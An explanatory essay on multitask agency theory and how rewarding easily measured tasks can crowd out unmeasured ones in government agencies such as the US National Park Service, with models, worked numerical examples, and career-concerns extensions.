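# Multitask agency theory and government agencies with conflicting missions

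## What goes wrong when one agency has several goals?

Multitask agency theory is the branch of economics that studies people and organisations who do several jobs on someone else's behalf. Its central question, the multitask problem, is how to motivate an agent who divides effort among tasks when some are easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, with schoolteachers, factory workers and salespeople among their examples. Jean Tirole (1993) applied the idea to ministries and regulators in *The Internal Organization of Government*. Eric Biber (2009) used it in *Too Many Things to Do* to explain why US federal agencies perform some of their duties well and others badly. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), since some governments have given one public body the job of both promoting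 the technology and guarding against its dangers.

The US National Park Service illustrates the difficulty. Congress created it through the *NPS Organic Act of 1916*, which directs it to "promote and regulate the use" of the parks, to conserve their scenery, historic objects and wildlife, and to provide for the public's enjoyment of them in ways that leave them unimpaired for future generations. These duties conflict in places such as California's Yosemite Valley. Biber points out that the service must protect the valley from air pollution while also admitting the millions of people who want to drive there. He reads the statute as putting conservation first, but that ranking does not determine how many hotels or car parks are too many.

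Park visits are easy to count. *National Park Visits Rose 13%. September Staffing Fell 17%* (Mercer, 2026) puts recreation visits for 2025 at 323,014,305. According to Local News 8's *Keeping up appearances at the National Parks* (2026), Yosemite's Facebook account announced in August 2026 that "The numbers are in!" and posted a short list of favourable visitor statistics. The condition of the land is harder to quantify. *Visitation is steady for national parks* (Galatas, 2026) reported in the same month that visitors were putting stress on the land and on ageing infrastructure. Such damage can build up slowly, and Biber notes that many of the rare species federal agencies must protect are secretive and hard to detect.

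Other agencies have the same problem. Biber cites the Food and Drug Administration, which must review new drugs promptly and also keep unsafe ones off the market, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which must encourage both civil aviation and its safety. A legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it is usually called a dual mandate. Congress has also given every federal agency certain duties, such as weighing environmental effects, reducing paperwork and answering requests for information, so by Biber's count no federal agency has only one goal.

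### Principals, agents and measures

A principal delegates work, and an agent does it. Congress is a principal and the Park Service is its agent. Within the service, the director is a principal and each park's superintendent is an agent. Delegation saves the principal time, but agents rarely want exactly what their principals want, and finding out what an agent is doing takes time or money.

Much of an agent's effort is hidden, since a committee in Washington cannot watch a ranger walk a fence line. The committee instead sees measures, such as the number of visits to a park. Most measures are noisy, meaning they depend on luck and circumstance as well as effort. A wet summer can reduce visits however well the staff run the park.

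It also matters whether a measure tracks an output or an outcome. An output is the work an agency does, and an outcome is the resulting change in the world. If an agency pulls weeds from forty acres to bring back native grasses, the weeding is the output and the return of the grasses is the outcome. Outputs are usually easier to count, but the principal usually cares about outcomes. *holding accountability to account* describes an early attempt to deal with this problem, a 1938 book by Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon on evaluating city services, including police, schools and parks. When one city had better outcomes than another, Ridley and Simon could not tell whether its staff worked harder and more competently or its conditions were easier. They concluded that numerical measures were mostly unsuitable for public services.

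Tasks also affect each other. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier. Directing traffic and counting bighorn sheep are substitutes, because a ranger who spends the morning on traffic has less time and energy left for the sheep. Pleasing hikers and protecting vegetation can be complements, because a well-kept trail pleases hikers and also keeps them off the plants, so fewer need replanting. Complementary tasks make the agent's work easier. They also help the principal, because a reward for one task encourages effort on the other.

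### What an agency and its staff can gain

Incentive strength is how much an agent's reward rises when measured performance rises. A salesperson on commission has strong incentives, while a clerk on a fixed salary has weak ones, which economists also call low-powered. Tirole observes that monetary incentives exist in government but are usually weak. Biber adds that civil service rules in the United States make it hard to dismiss employees, demote them, or cut their pay.

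Officials have other incentives. Tirole thinks their main motive may be career concerns, meaning the wish to look able to those who will later decide on a promotion, a job in the private sector or, for politicians, re-election. Congress can also reward or punish an agency as a whole by raising or cutting its budget, widening or narrowing its jurisdiction, or summoning its head to an unpleasant hearing. The president can block its initiatives, remove its political appointees and change the White House's budget request for it.

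Relief from hostile hearings can be a significant reward, because executives spend a great deal of their time dealing with overseers. Tirole cites one estimate that the manager of a US weapons programme spends thirty to fifty per cent of working time defending the project inside the Defense Department and Congress. Wider jurisdiction, by contrast, is a doubtful reward, since some agencies refuse new assignments.

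All of these rewards and penalties are blunt, and using them takes up the principal's time and attention. Members of Congress have to call a hearing and sit through it, and White House staff have to notice a failure and work out a suitable response. Biber concludes that any remedy that needs much of the principal's attention undoes part of the benefit of delegating. These demands also give a busy principal a reason to rely on whatever figures are easiest to read.

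### How government differs from a firm

Companies have multitask problems too, and Tirole stresses that government differs from them only in degree. If a legislature could assign a weight to every goal and measure them all, it could reward an agency on the weighted total as readily as shareholders reward a manager on profit, however many goals the agency had.

In practice, some goals are hard to measure. Tirole asks who will reliably measure the State Department's performance in "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States". There is also no agreement on how much weight each goal should get. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, is told to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if it could measure both pollution and cost exactly, the right balance would depend on the available technology, unemployment and even atmospheric conditions, and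 nobody can write all of that into a reward scheme in advance.

Shareholders can also judge a firm's managers by comparing the firm with its rivals. Comparing General Motors with Ford, for example, removes the effect of luck that affects the whole car industry. The US tax authority can compare one collector with another, but the authority as a whole can be compared only with its counterparts abroad. Hospitals, schools and cities do have competitors, so they differ less from firms in this respect.

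A public agency's principals are ultimately the people, who disagree with one another and change their minds, whereas a company's investors broadly share one lasting goal, a higher total value. A long-term public project that looks legitimate today may therefore not look so tomorrow. The agency's principals are also scattered. Congressional committees resemble a board of directors but have motives of their own, and voters who want to replace an agency's poor managers must usually replace the whole government. The parks are a recent example of shifting demands. PBS News' *National parks under strain from Trump's construction projects and political pressure* (2026) describes orders to revise exhibits as well as the president's building projects. A later president could reverse such orders.

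Tirole concludes from these features that formal incentives in government should be weak, because strong rewards for the measurable goals would endanger the others. A tax collector on a generous commission would bring in more revenue but might antagonise more taxpayers. A postal service under pressure to cut costs without slowing delivery would make more mistakes. Tirole conjectures that such concerns about quality matter more in government than in business. He also allows that monitoring may play as large a part in government as in companies, even when incentives are weak.

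### Slacking, capture and misallocated effort

An agency may neglect part of its mandate because its staff are lazy or because an industry has captured them. Critics tend to give one of these two explanations, but the multitask problem is different from both.

Slacking means that the agent supplies less effort in total than the principal wants. In a park, it would be rangers who go home at three. Capture means that an official uses public power to serve an interest group. Tirole traces it to information: officials know more than the politicians above them, and each group gains if they pass on only the facts that suit it. A superintendent who buries a report on erosion to please a hotel company would be a case. Misallocated effort needs no idleness and no hotel company. The staff work full weeks and favour nobody, yet they spend their hours on roads and campgrounds, because the budget committee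 asks about roads and campgrounds, and they leave the sheep uncounted. This is crowding out in the sense that matters here: the agency loses effort on one task because another task brings a reward. (Psychologists use the same phrase for the loss of inner motivation through payment, which is a different effect.)

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen another or leave it unsolved. Checking results more closely and rewarding officials accordingly is a natural answer to slacking, but it makes misallocation worse if the checks cover only the countable part of the job. In Tirole's account, one answer to capture is to bind officials to rigid rules, so that interest groups have less to gain from influencing them. Such rules don't correct misallocation unless they cover the neglected task, such as counting the sheep.

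Biber's main theoretical point is that an agency can misallocate its effort even when it is not slacking, has not been captured and wants what Congress wants. If Congress were certain that an agency shared its aims, it would not need to monitor anything and could reward success on every goal. But Congress is never certain, so it sets up a system of monitoring and reward. That system favours the tasks on which an agency can prove its success, so loyal and disloyal agencies have the same incentive to concentrate on those tasks.

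The argument that having several goals distorts an agency's work is persuasive up to a point. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when principal and agent share the same objective, offering no performance reward produces the ideal result. The distortion thus comes from the reward system rather than the number of goals, and it occurs only if staff care about the reward. A superintendent devoted solely to conservation could ignore the budget committee's questions, but might also attend to the roads to protect the money for conservation. Shared aims therefore reduce the distortion without removing it, and how much remains in a given agency has to be determined from evidence.

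### The popular claim and its conditions

People outside academia often reduce the multitask problem to the slogan "what gets measured gets done", and conclude that the easily measured goal wins. This worry is older than the formal theory. V. F. Ridgway warned of it in a 1956 article. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, the article describes public employment interviewers whose superiors judged them by the number of interviews they conducted. They interviewed fast and placed very few applicants in jobs. In 1975, Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected similar cases, including universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

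Ridgway's interviewers were gaming their measure, which means they improved the figure without improving what it was meant to measure. Gaming can occur even in a job with a single goal. The claim about several goals also covers honest work that improves the measured task while another task suffers.

That claim depends on two conditions that the slogan omits. First, the tasks must compete for the same time, staff or money. If they are complements, effort on the measured task also helps the unmeasured one, and measurement may improve both. Second, one task must be easier to measure than the other. If an agency could count sheep as cheaply and reliably as cars, a committee could reward both, and if it could count neither, no figure would shift effort toward one or the other.

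Finally, rewards must depend on the measures. Biber says that agents put more effort into easily measured tasks at least where the principal bases its incentives on those measurements. A fixed salary removes the direct incentive to favor those tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that paying one can be the principal's best choice even when good measures of output exist.

The link between measure and reward can be informal, however. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, quotes Ridgway's remark that people probably read even purely informational measures as definitions of what is important in a job. Austin adds that staff find it hard to believe a promise to use a figure only for information unless they have unusual trust in their managers. An agency that publishes a number without attaching a bonus to it may therefore still influence what its staff do, especially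 if they care about their careers.

The Park Service meets the first two conditions in part. Managing traffic and protecting wildlife take up the same rangers' time, and visits are easier to count than rare animals. The link between visitor numbers and rewards is much less clear. Mercer reports that visits in 2025 were 13% higher than in 2000, while September staffing had fallen by 17% since 2000 and permanent June staffing by 23% since 2024. If high visitor numbers reliably brought the service more resources, its workforce should have grown. Superintendents may still receive praise for high numbers, or the director may face easier questioning from a committee, but someone would have to show that before blaming the visitor count for the state of the land.

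## Why does rewarding a measurable task draw effort from one that cannot be measured?

Holmstrom and Milgrom built their model partly to explain why employment contracts so often specify a fixed wage, when earlier theory implied that employers should reward results wherever they could measure them. They argue that when an agent has several tasks, rewarding one makes the agent work harder but also shifts the agent's attention towards that task. The principal can lose more from this shift than it gains from the extra work.

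### The model

In the park example, the superintendent answers to the director of the service and puts effort t1 into managing visitors and t2 into protecting wildlife. The director receives a benefit B(t1, t2), which rises with both efforts. The superintendent bears a private cost C(t1, t2) in tiredness, boredom and lost time. The cost function is strictly convex, which means roughly that each further hour is harder to bear than the one before.

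The director sees only a noisy signal of the work on visitors, x1 = t1 + e, where the noise e has mean zero and variance s², and has no signal of the work on wildlife. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they cannot. Their general model allows any number of tasks and signals.

The director pays a wage w = a1·x1 + k, where k is a salary and a1 is the incentive strength. A linear wage discourages the agent from manipulating the timing of results. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the target is already met, or out of reach, the salesperson gains by pushing sales into the next month. Under a constant commission, each additional sale earns the same amount, so delaying it gains nothing. In a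 1987 article, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a linear wage is best when the agent can watch results accumulate and adjust effort along the way. They thought the model most suitable for pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

The last ingredient is risk. The superintendent dislikes uncertain pay, and the number r measures how strongly. The model assumes that this dislike does not change with wealth. An uncertain wage is then worth less to the superintendent than a certain one with the same average, by the amount ½·r·a1²·s². The job as a whole is worth

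a1·t1 + k − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·a1²·s².

The superintendent picks the two efforts that make this as large as possible. Write C1 for the cost of a little more effort on visitors and C2 for the cost of a little more on wildlife. If the superintendent does some of each task, the solution satisfies two conditions:

C1 = a1 and C2 = 0.

The superintendent puts effort into visitor work until the reward for doing a little more only just makes up for the added burden. Wildlife work brings no reward, so the superintendent does it only as long as it is enjoyable.

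Crowding out follows from these two conditions. Suppose the director raises a1 and the superintendent spends more time on visitor work such as traffic. If the tasks are substitutes, C12, which measures how much harder one task becomes as the superintendent does more of the other, is positive. The extra visitor work therefore pushes C2 above zero at the old level of wildlife work, and the superintendent cuts back on wildlife work until C2 returns to zero. Each extra unit of visitor work reduces wildlife work by C12/C22 units, where C22 measures how much harder wildlife work becomes as the superintendent does more of it.

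### The best reward

The salary k only moves money from one party to the other, so the best contract maximises their combined value, B − C − ½·r·a1²·s², given how the superintendent will respond to it.

Consider a director who raises a1 just enough to obtain one more unit of visitor work. The director gains B1, the value of that unit, and loses B2·C12/C22, the value of the wildlife work that disappears. The superintendent's own cost rises by a1, because C1 = a1. The cost of risk rises too, by r·s²·a1 for each unit of increase in the reward, and one more unit of visitor work requires an increase of C11 − C12²/C22. At the best reward the gains and losses balance:

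B1 − B2·C12/C22 = a1 + r·s²·a1·(C11 − C12²/C22).

Solving for a1 gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward to allow for risk. It grows when the agent is more averse to risk (r), when the signal is noisier (s²), and when the agent responds less to rewards. The bracket C11 − C12²/C22 measures this last factor as the increase in reward needed to obtain one more unit of effort.

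The problem remains even when visitor work is measured perfectly. When s² is zero, the denominator is 1, but the numerator still includes the displaced wildlife work. The numerator can be negative, and the director would then want to charge the superintendent for good visitor figures. But a superintendent who can lower those figures without any personal loss would do so to avoid the charge, so the best reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to show that a principal may be right to offer no reward for a desirable task, even one that the principal can measure perfectly.

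### A worked example

Let the superintendent's cost be

C = t1²/2 + t2²/2 + t1·t2/2 − t1 − t2.

The squared terms make each task harder as the superintendent does more of it, and the product term makes the tasks substitutes. The last two terms mean that the superintendent enjoys a certain amount of both. The conditions for the superintendent's choice become t1 + t2/2 − 1 = a1 and t2 + t1/2 − 1 = 0, which give t1 = 2/3 + 4a1/3 and t2 = 2/3 − 2a1/3.

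| Reward a1 | Visitor work t1 | Wildlife work t2 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

As the reward rises, total effort increases but wildlife work falls to zero. A director who checked only whether staff were busy would see no problem with the reward of 1.

The best reward depends on b, the value of a unit of wildlife work relative to a unit of visitor work, in the benefit B = t1 + b·t2. If r·s² is 1, the bracket in the formula equals 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, and the best reward is (1 − b/2)/1.75. It is 0.57 when wildlife work has no value to the director (b = 0), 0.29 when both kinds of work are equally valuable (b = 1), and zero when wildlife work is worth twice as much (b = 2). In the last case the director does best to pay a flat salary, even though the director values visitor work and can measure it.

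### When the tasks help each other

The result reverses if the tasks are complements. If the sign of the product term in the cost function changes, so that C12 is −1/2, then t1 = 2 + 4a1/3 and t2 = 2 + 2a1/3. A reward for visitor work then also increases wildlife work, and the director should set a higher reward when wildlife matters more.

| Value of wildlife work (b) | Best reward, substitutes | Best reward, independent tasks | Best reward, complements |
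|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.14 |

When the tasks are independent, the value of wildlife work does not change the best reward, because the reward does not affect the amount of wildlife work. When they are complements and b = 2, the best reward exceeds 1, the value of a unit of visitor work itself, because the director is also paying for the wildlife work that comes with it.

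Rewarding one mission helps another only if work on the first makes work on the second easier for the staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that complementarity in the principal's benefit has no similar effect on the reward. Congress, for example, may believe that a park with thriving wildlife attracts more visitors and that visitors build support for conservation. The two goals would then be complements for Congress, but the superintendent would still have only one morning to divide between traffic and sheep.

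### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 describes an extreme case. A homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's care, meaning courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail. The proposition rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the burden of the work on the builder depends only on the total hours, not on how they are divided between speed and care. The second is that a job done without any care is worth nothing. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no reward for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk.

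The proof compares a fixed wage with a reward and a penalty for punctuality. Suppose the builder is happy to work up to T hours without extra pay. Under a fixed wage, the builder works T hours and does not mind how they are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for the best mixture. Now add a reward for punctuality, however small. An hour on speed takes the same effort as an hour on care but pays more, so the builder spends every hour on speed. With no care, the job is worth nothing. The builder also works longer than T hours, which adds to the cost. A penalty for punctuality also fails, because the builder would avoid all work on speed and stop before T hours, whereas a fixed wage could get the full T hours of care. The argument does not depend on risk, so it holds even when r is zero.

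This argument requires a builder who will do some work unpaid. If T were zero, a builder on a fixed wage would take no care, so withholding the reward for punctuality would protect nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that unpaid effort does not affect the solution in single-task models, so earlier theorists could safely assume there was none. With several tasks, it can determine the solution. Likewise, without the terms −t1 − t2 in the cost function, which represent enjoyment of the work, the superintendent would do no wildlife work at any reward, and the best reward would be 0.5 however valuable wildlife is. Weak incentives are therefore useful because they protect effort that staff already want to give.

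Proposition 1 is a limiting case, not a general prediction. The smallest reward removes all care only because the builder is indifferent between the tasks. A builder who took some pride in careful work would give up only some of that care for a small reward, as the superintendent does in the worked example. Holmstrom and Milgrom list two related limitations of the model: it treats all activities as equal substitutes, and it leaves out complements.

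Holmström and Milgrom offer some evidence from building contracts. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality, and a reward for speed is less likely to harm it. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would void a clause about timing.

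A principal with even a poor measure of the second task can reward both tasks. Holmström explains that if the tasks are perfect substitutes and the second is essential, the two rewards must be equal, or the agent will drop the task that pays less. The poorer measure limits both rewards, because a strong reward tied to a noisy measure exposes the agent to too much risk. As that measure becomes worthless, both rewards fall to zero.

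### Distorted measures

The visitor figure is a fair, if noisy, measure of the superintendent's visitor work. Many measures, by contrast, can be gamed. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analysed contracts that pay on something other than the principal's real objective. He showed that these contracts do not in general produce the ideal result, even when the agent does not mind risk. How well they work depends on how closely the measure is related to the objective.

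In Holmström's simple version, an agent has two activities, e1 and e2. The principal values only e1, but the measure is their sum, x = e1 + e2, so e2 only manipulates the measure. Suppose the agent's cost is e1²/2 + e2²/2 and the reward per unit of x is a. The agent then sets both activities equal to a, which gives the principal a benefit of a at a total cost to the agent of a², for a net value of a − a². A reward of 1, the full value of a unit of e1, produces no net value because the cost of the manipulation cancels the net gain from the useful work. The best reward is 0.5, which produces a net value of 0.25. If the principal could pay for e1 alone, the net value could reach 0.5.

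The example shows why accuracy is a poor test of a measure. The figure x has no noise, yet half of what it records is worthless. Holmström remarks that employees tend to like accounting measures they can control, such as costs, but these are often only loosely related to the value the employees create. He treats Baker's problem and the problem of the unmeasured task as two cases of one general model. In both, the way to address the problem through pay is to weaken the reward.

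### What is best and what happens

The 1991 theorems describe the best reward for a principal who knows the benefits, the agent's costs and the agent's attitude to risk. Such a principal will foresee that rewarding the measured task draws effort from the unmeasured one, and will weaken the reward. The more valuable the unmeasured task, the weaker the reward for the measured one. The slogan that the measured goal always wins is a different kind of claim, a prediction about behaviour.

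Even the best reward can draw some effort away from the unmeasured task. When both kinds of work are equally valuable, the superintendent's wildlife work falls from 0.67 under a flat salary to 0.48 under the best reward of 0.29. The director accepts this loss because visitor work rises from 0.67 to 1.05. When wildlife work is worth twice as much as visitor work, the director pays no reward and wildlife work does not fall. Serious neglect of a task that matters therefore requires a further cause that is not part of the theorems. The principal may make a mistake, be unable to keep incentives weak, or not value the neglected task.

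Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory mostly with cases in which principals do weaken incentives. In the fast-food industry of the time, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the others. A franchisee kept at least 90% of sales after paying royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because the franchisee owns it. An employed manager lacks that reason, and a strong reward for current sales would draw the manager's attention away from long-term value. They also cite research on electronics companies, which found that the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent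 agents on commission. These patterns in companies' choice of contracts fit the theory, but they do not show how much effort anyone withdrew from an unmeasured task.

#### Mistakes

A principal who overlooks the unmeasured task can set a reward that does no better than a flat salary, or even does worse. Suppose wildlife and visitor work are equally valuable, but the director forgets about wildlife and sets the reward for visitor work at 0.57 instead of the best level, 0.29. After subtracting the superintendent's costs and the cost of risk, the total value is 2.00 instead of 2.10. A flat salary would also have produced 2.00, so the mistake loses the entire gain from rewarding visitor work. If wildlife work is worth twice as much as visitor work, the same mistake reduces the total from 2.67 under a flat salary to 2.29.

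Such mistakes are easy to make. To apply the formula, the director must know how much wildlife work superintendents give up for each extra unit of visitor work, and by assumption nobody measures wildlife work. Holmström describes several organisations that went wrong:

- The US bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers daily on sales of additional products. Some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned.
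- In Atlanta's public schools, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. Holmström calls the scandal an unintended consequence of the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which had raised the stakes of testing.
- BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Holmström thinks this pressure was probably one of the causes, because small delays in repairing backup systems can seem to carry little risk.

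The first two cases are examples of gaming, and they fit Baker's model better than they fit the story of the superintendent. Only the BP case involves a measured task displacing a less measurable one, and Holmström cautions that explanations of it differ widely. He chose all three cases to illustrate a danger, so they provide little evidence of how often principals misjudge the incentives they set.

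#### Incentives that nobody can keep weak

A principal may also know that weak incentives are best but be unable to maintain them. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) study firms that compete for talented workers. Each worker has one task that the firm can reward, such as trading profits, and another that depends on the worker's own ethics, such as managing risk or cooperating with colleagues. If firms can observe each worker's ability, they choose fairly weak incentives, as in the 1991 model. If they can't, they use large bonuses to attract the most able workers, who gain most from them. Under perfect competition, these bonuses always exceed the level best for society. A single employer facing no competition sets them too low, so an intermediate amount of competition is best.

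Bénabou and Tirole quote Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, who told the US inquiry into the financial crisis that a bank that held back would lose its people to others. They also cite studies finding that variable pay rose and fixed pay fell after deregulation in American banking. Those studies support the claim that competition strengthens incentives, but the further claim that risk management suffered as a result rests more on the model and on testimony such as Weill's.

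Public agencies may face less pressure to reward measurable results. In *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*, Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004) model teachers who can either build their pupils' knowledge or drill them for tests. Parents cannot observe knowledge, so they offer more pay to teachers whose pupils score well, and in a competitive market they cannot commit to stop. A private school can obscure individual teachers' results by having them work in teams, but an owner who knows which teachers are best may secretly reward them. A government may be able to credibly commit to weak incentives, partly because it is compared less with rivals and partly because politicians are unsure of re-election anyway.

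On this account, some features of government that look like defects help protect work that nobody can measure. One is the tax authority's lack of competitors, which Tirole described. But a government that can keep incentives weak does not always do so. Congress, for example, passed the testing law behind the Atlanta scandal.

#### Goals that the principal does not share

In the formula, B is the benefit as judged by whoever sets the reward. If the public thinks wildlife is twice as valuable as visitor numbers but the director cares only about visitors, the director will set the reward at 0.57, and wildlife work will fall from 0.67 to 0.29. Teaching the director more about incentives would not change this outcome, because the reward already serves the director's goal. This possibility matters more for a public agency than for most firms because an agency has many principals who disagree.

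The same reasoning applies to rewards other than bonuses. Holmström says that multitask problems take much the same form when people are motivated by their careers, although officials who work for reputation need a separate model.

### When the principal can change what it measures

In the 1991 model, the quality of each measure is fixed. Later theorists let the principal choose what to measure, which allows remedies other than weaker rewards.

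*Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) gives the example of a supermarket cashier who must scan goods skilfully and also be pleasant to customers. Better scanner data make slow scanning easier to catch, so the cashier comes to fear neglecting scanning more than being cold to customers. For parameter values that the paper describes as reasonable, the employer should then shift resources from analysing scanner data to analysing customer feedback. An organisation that simply collected more of whichever data became easier to collect would instead put more resources into scanner data.

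Principals can also use a supervisor's judgement to assess work that cannot be measured, but the agent cannot prove that judgement in court and so has to trust the supervisor to honour it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that objective and subjective measures can support each other. In some circumstances, better objective measures make the working relationship more valuable, which gives the firm less reason to break its word, so the best contract puts more weight on judgement. Measuring one task more therefore need not reduce attention to the rest of the job, at least where the two sides expect to keep working together.

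Another choice is how to turn results into a published rating. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) examines agents who can do productive work or engage in window dressing, which improves only appearances. The design of the rating can sometimes ease this problem. In other cases, any design that changes the incentive for productive work also changes the incentive for window dressing, so the principal still faces the trade-off in Baker's model.

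Holmstrom and Milgrom also simplified by leaving out change over time, acknowledging that their agents work on the same tasks throughout and never learn how difficult those tasks are. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) contains what its author believes to be the first dynamic version of the multitask problem. In this version, an entrepreneur searches for a solution and bears the private cost of widening the search to new ideas. The investor sees only whether the search succeeds, not which ideas the entrepreneur is working on, so the investor can pay a bonus only for success. The setting resembles research more than routine administration.

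The later result closest to a government agency's position concerns an agent with several principals who want different things. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which a principal's decision to monitor depends on other events. The agent can then come to see the tasks as complementary ways of raising income, even though they compete for the same effort, so the principals can offer stronger rewards without setting one task against another. The result requires the agent's dislike of risk to decline fast enough as wealth increases, whereas in the 1991 model it is constant. Contingent monitoring also works through the agent's income, so it is less useful for officials whose pay hardly varies with their results.

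## What if officials work for reputation and career promotion instead of bonuses?

A superintendent on a flat salary may still work hard in the hope of running a larger park. *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) describes a debate about whether this motive is enough. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers need no incentive contracts because concern for their careers disciplines them. In 1982, Bengt Holmström modeled this concern and showed that it is not enough to produce the right amount of effort.

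### Working hard to look able

The simplest version of the model has two periods, today and tomorrow. An official's performance today is

x = θ + e,

where θ is talent and e is effort. Nobody knows the official's talent, not even the official, but everyone knows the average. Everyone also sees x, though nobody can write it into a contract, so today's wage is fixed. Tomorrow employers compete for the official and pay a wage equal to the talent they infer from x.

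Suppose these observers expect an effort of e*. They subtract it from the result, x, and take x − e* as their estimate of talent. One more unit of effort therefore raises perceived talent, and tomorrow's wage, by one unit. The official values a unit of tomorrow's money at δ units today, and so works until the marginal cost of effort equals δ. If effort costs e²/2 and δ is 0.9, the official chooses an effort of 0.9, slightly below the ideal level of 1. Observers aren't misled by this effort, because they expect it and deduct it, but an official who worked less would look less able than they are.

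Career concerns motivate officials less when luck affects their results. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, restate Holmström's result for performance that includes random noise. If v is the variance of talent and s the variance of the noise, a unit of effort raises perceived talent by v/(v + s). When the two variances are equal, observers attribute half of any surprise to luck, and effort in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Effort also falls when v is small, because observers already know the official's ability well and new results barely change their opinion.

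Tirole draws four conditions from the model. First, the people who decide on jobs, career promotions or votes must see the performance. Second, the performance must indicate something about the official's ability in later tasks. Third, the official must care enough about the future. Fourth, impressing observers must not be too difficult. A superintendent about to retire does not meet the third condition. Wildlife work that nobody at headquarters hears about does not meet the first, however much the superintendent cares about promotion.

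### When talent shows only through effort

In Holmström's model, talent adds the same amount to performance whether or not the official works. Tirole, drawing on joint research with Mathias Dewatripont, argues that results often reveal talent only if the official attends to the task. In his version, talent multiplies effort:

x = θe.

Observers who expect an effort of e* now estimate talent by dividing the result x by e*. If average talent is m, an official who chooses effort e can expect an estimate of m·e/e*. The official's best choice equals e* when effort times its marginal cost equals δm. If the cost of effort is e²/2, δ = 0.9 and m = 1, then e² = 0.9 and effort is about 0.95.

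In a second solution, the official makes no effort. If observers expect no effort, they learn nothing from the result and pay the average wage whatever happens, so the official has no reason to work. Tirole calls the outcome with effort the focused equilibrium and the one without it the unfocused equilibrium. In both, observers' expectations are correct and the official gains nothing by acting differently.

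The unfocused equilibrium depends on what observers would think if an official unexpectedly worked. Tirole first assumes, implausibly, that they would take a good result as a sign of below-average talent. He prefers a version with noise, in which observers who expect no effort attribute any result to luck. In that version, the equilibrium survives small changes to the model if even the first bit of effort is unpleasant, but it is less secure if staff enjoy part of their work.

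Officials who do not know their own ability prefer to go unwatched. Observers judge talent correctly on average in both equilibria, so the expected wage tomorrow is the same, but effort lowers the official's payoff by 0.45 in the focused equilibrium. The employer prefers the focused equilibrium because average performance is 0.95 there and zero in the other. This comparison assumes that today's wage is the same in both, which Tirole considers a good approximation for civil servants.

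One of his examples is a lawyer at the US Department of Justice who tries to win as many cases as possible instead of choosing cases that make economic sense. An economic analysis of those cases would reveal little about the lawyer's talent. If superiors and law firms understand this, they ignore the economics when they judge the lawyer, so it makes sense for the lawyer to ignore it too.

### Dividing effort between two tasks

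An official with two tasks produces two results, x1 = θe1 + ε1 and x2 = θe2 + ε2, where θ is the official's talent, which helps with both tasks, e1 and e2 are the effort spent on each, and ε1 and ε2 are noise. In Tirole's example, the official has a fixed amount of effort, say 1, and decides only how to divide it between the tasks.

Observers give each result a weight that depends on how much effort they think went into it, because a result says nothing about talent if the official did no work on that task. Let talent have mean 1 and variance 1, and let each noise term have variance 1. If observers expect efforts e1* and e2*, one more unit of effort on the first task raises perceived talent by

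e1*/(1 + e1*² + e2*²),

and the same expression with e2* on top applies to the second task.

| Division that observers expect | Gain from a unit on task 1 | Gain from a unit on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All on task 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 60% on task 1 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All on task 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

When observers expect an official to put all their effort into one task, the official gains nothing from working on the other, and so does what observers expect. Either task can therefore become the single mission. The official may also divide effort equally, which Tirole calls a composite mission. The public may want a composite mission, but it gives the official a weaker motive to work, because a unit of effort raises perceived talent by 1/3 instead of 1/2. Half the effort goes into each result while the noise in each stays the same, so talent is harder to infer.

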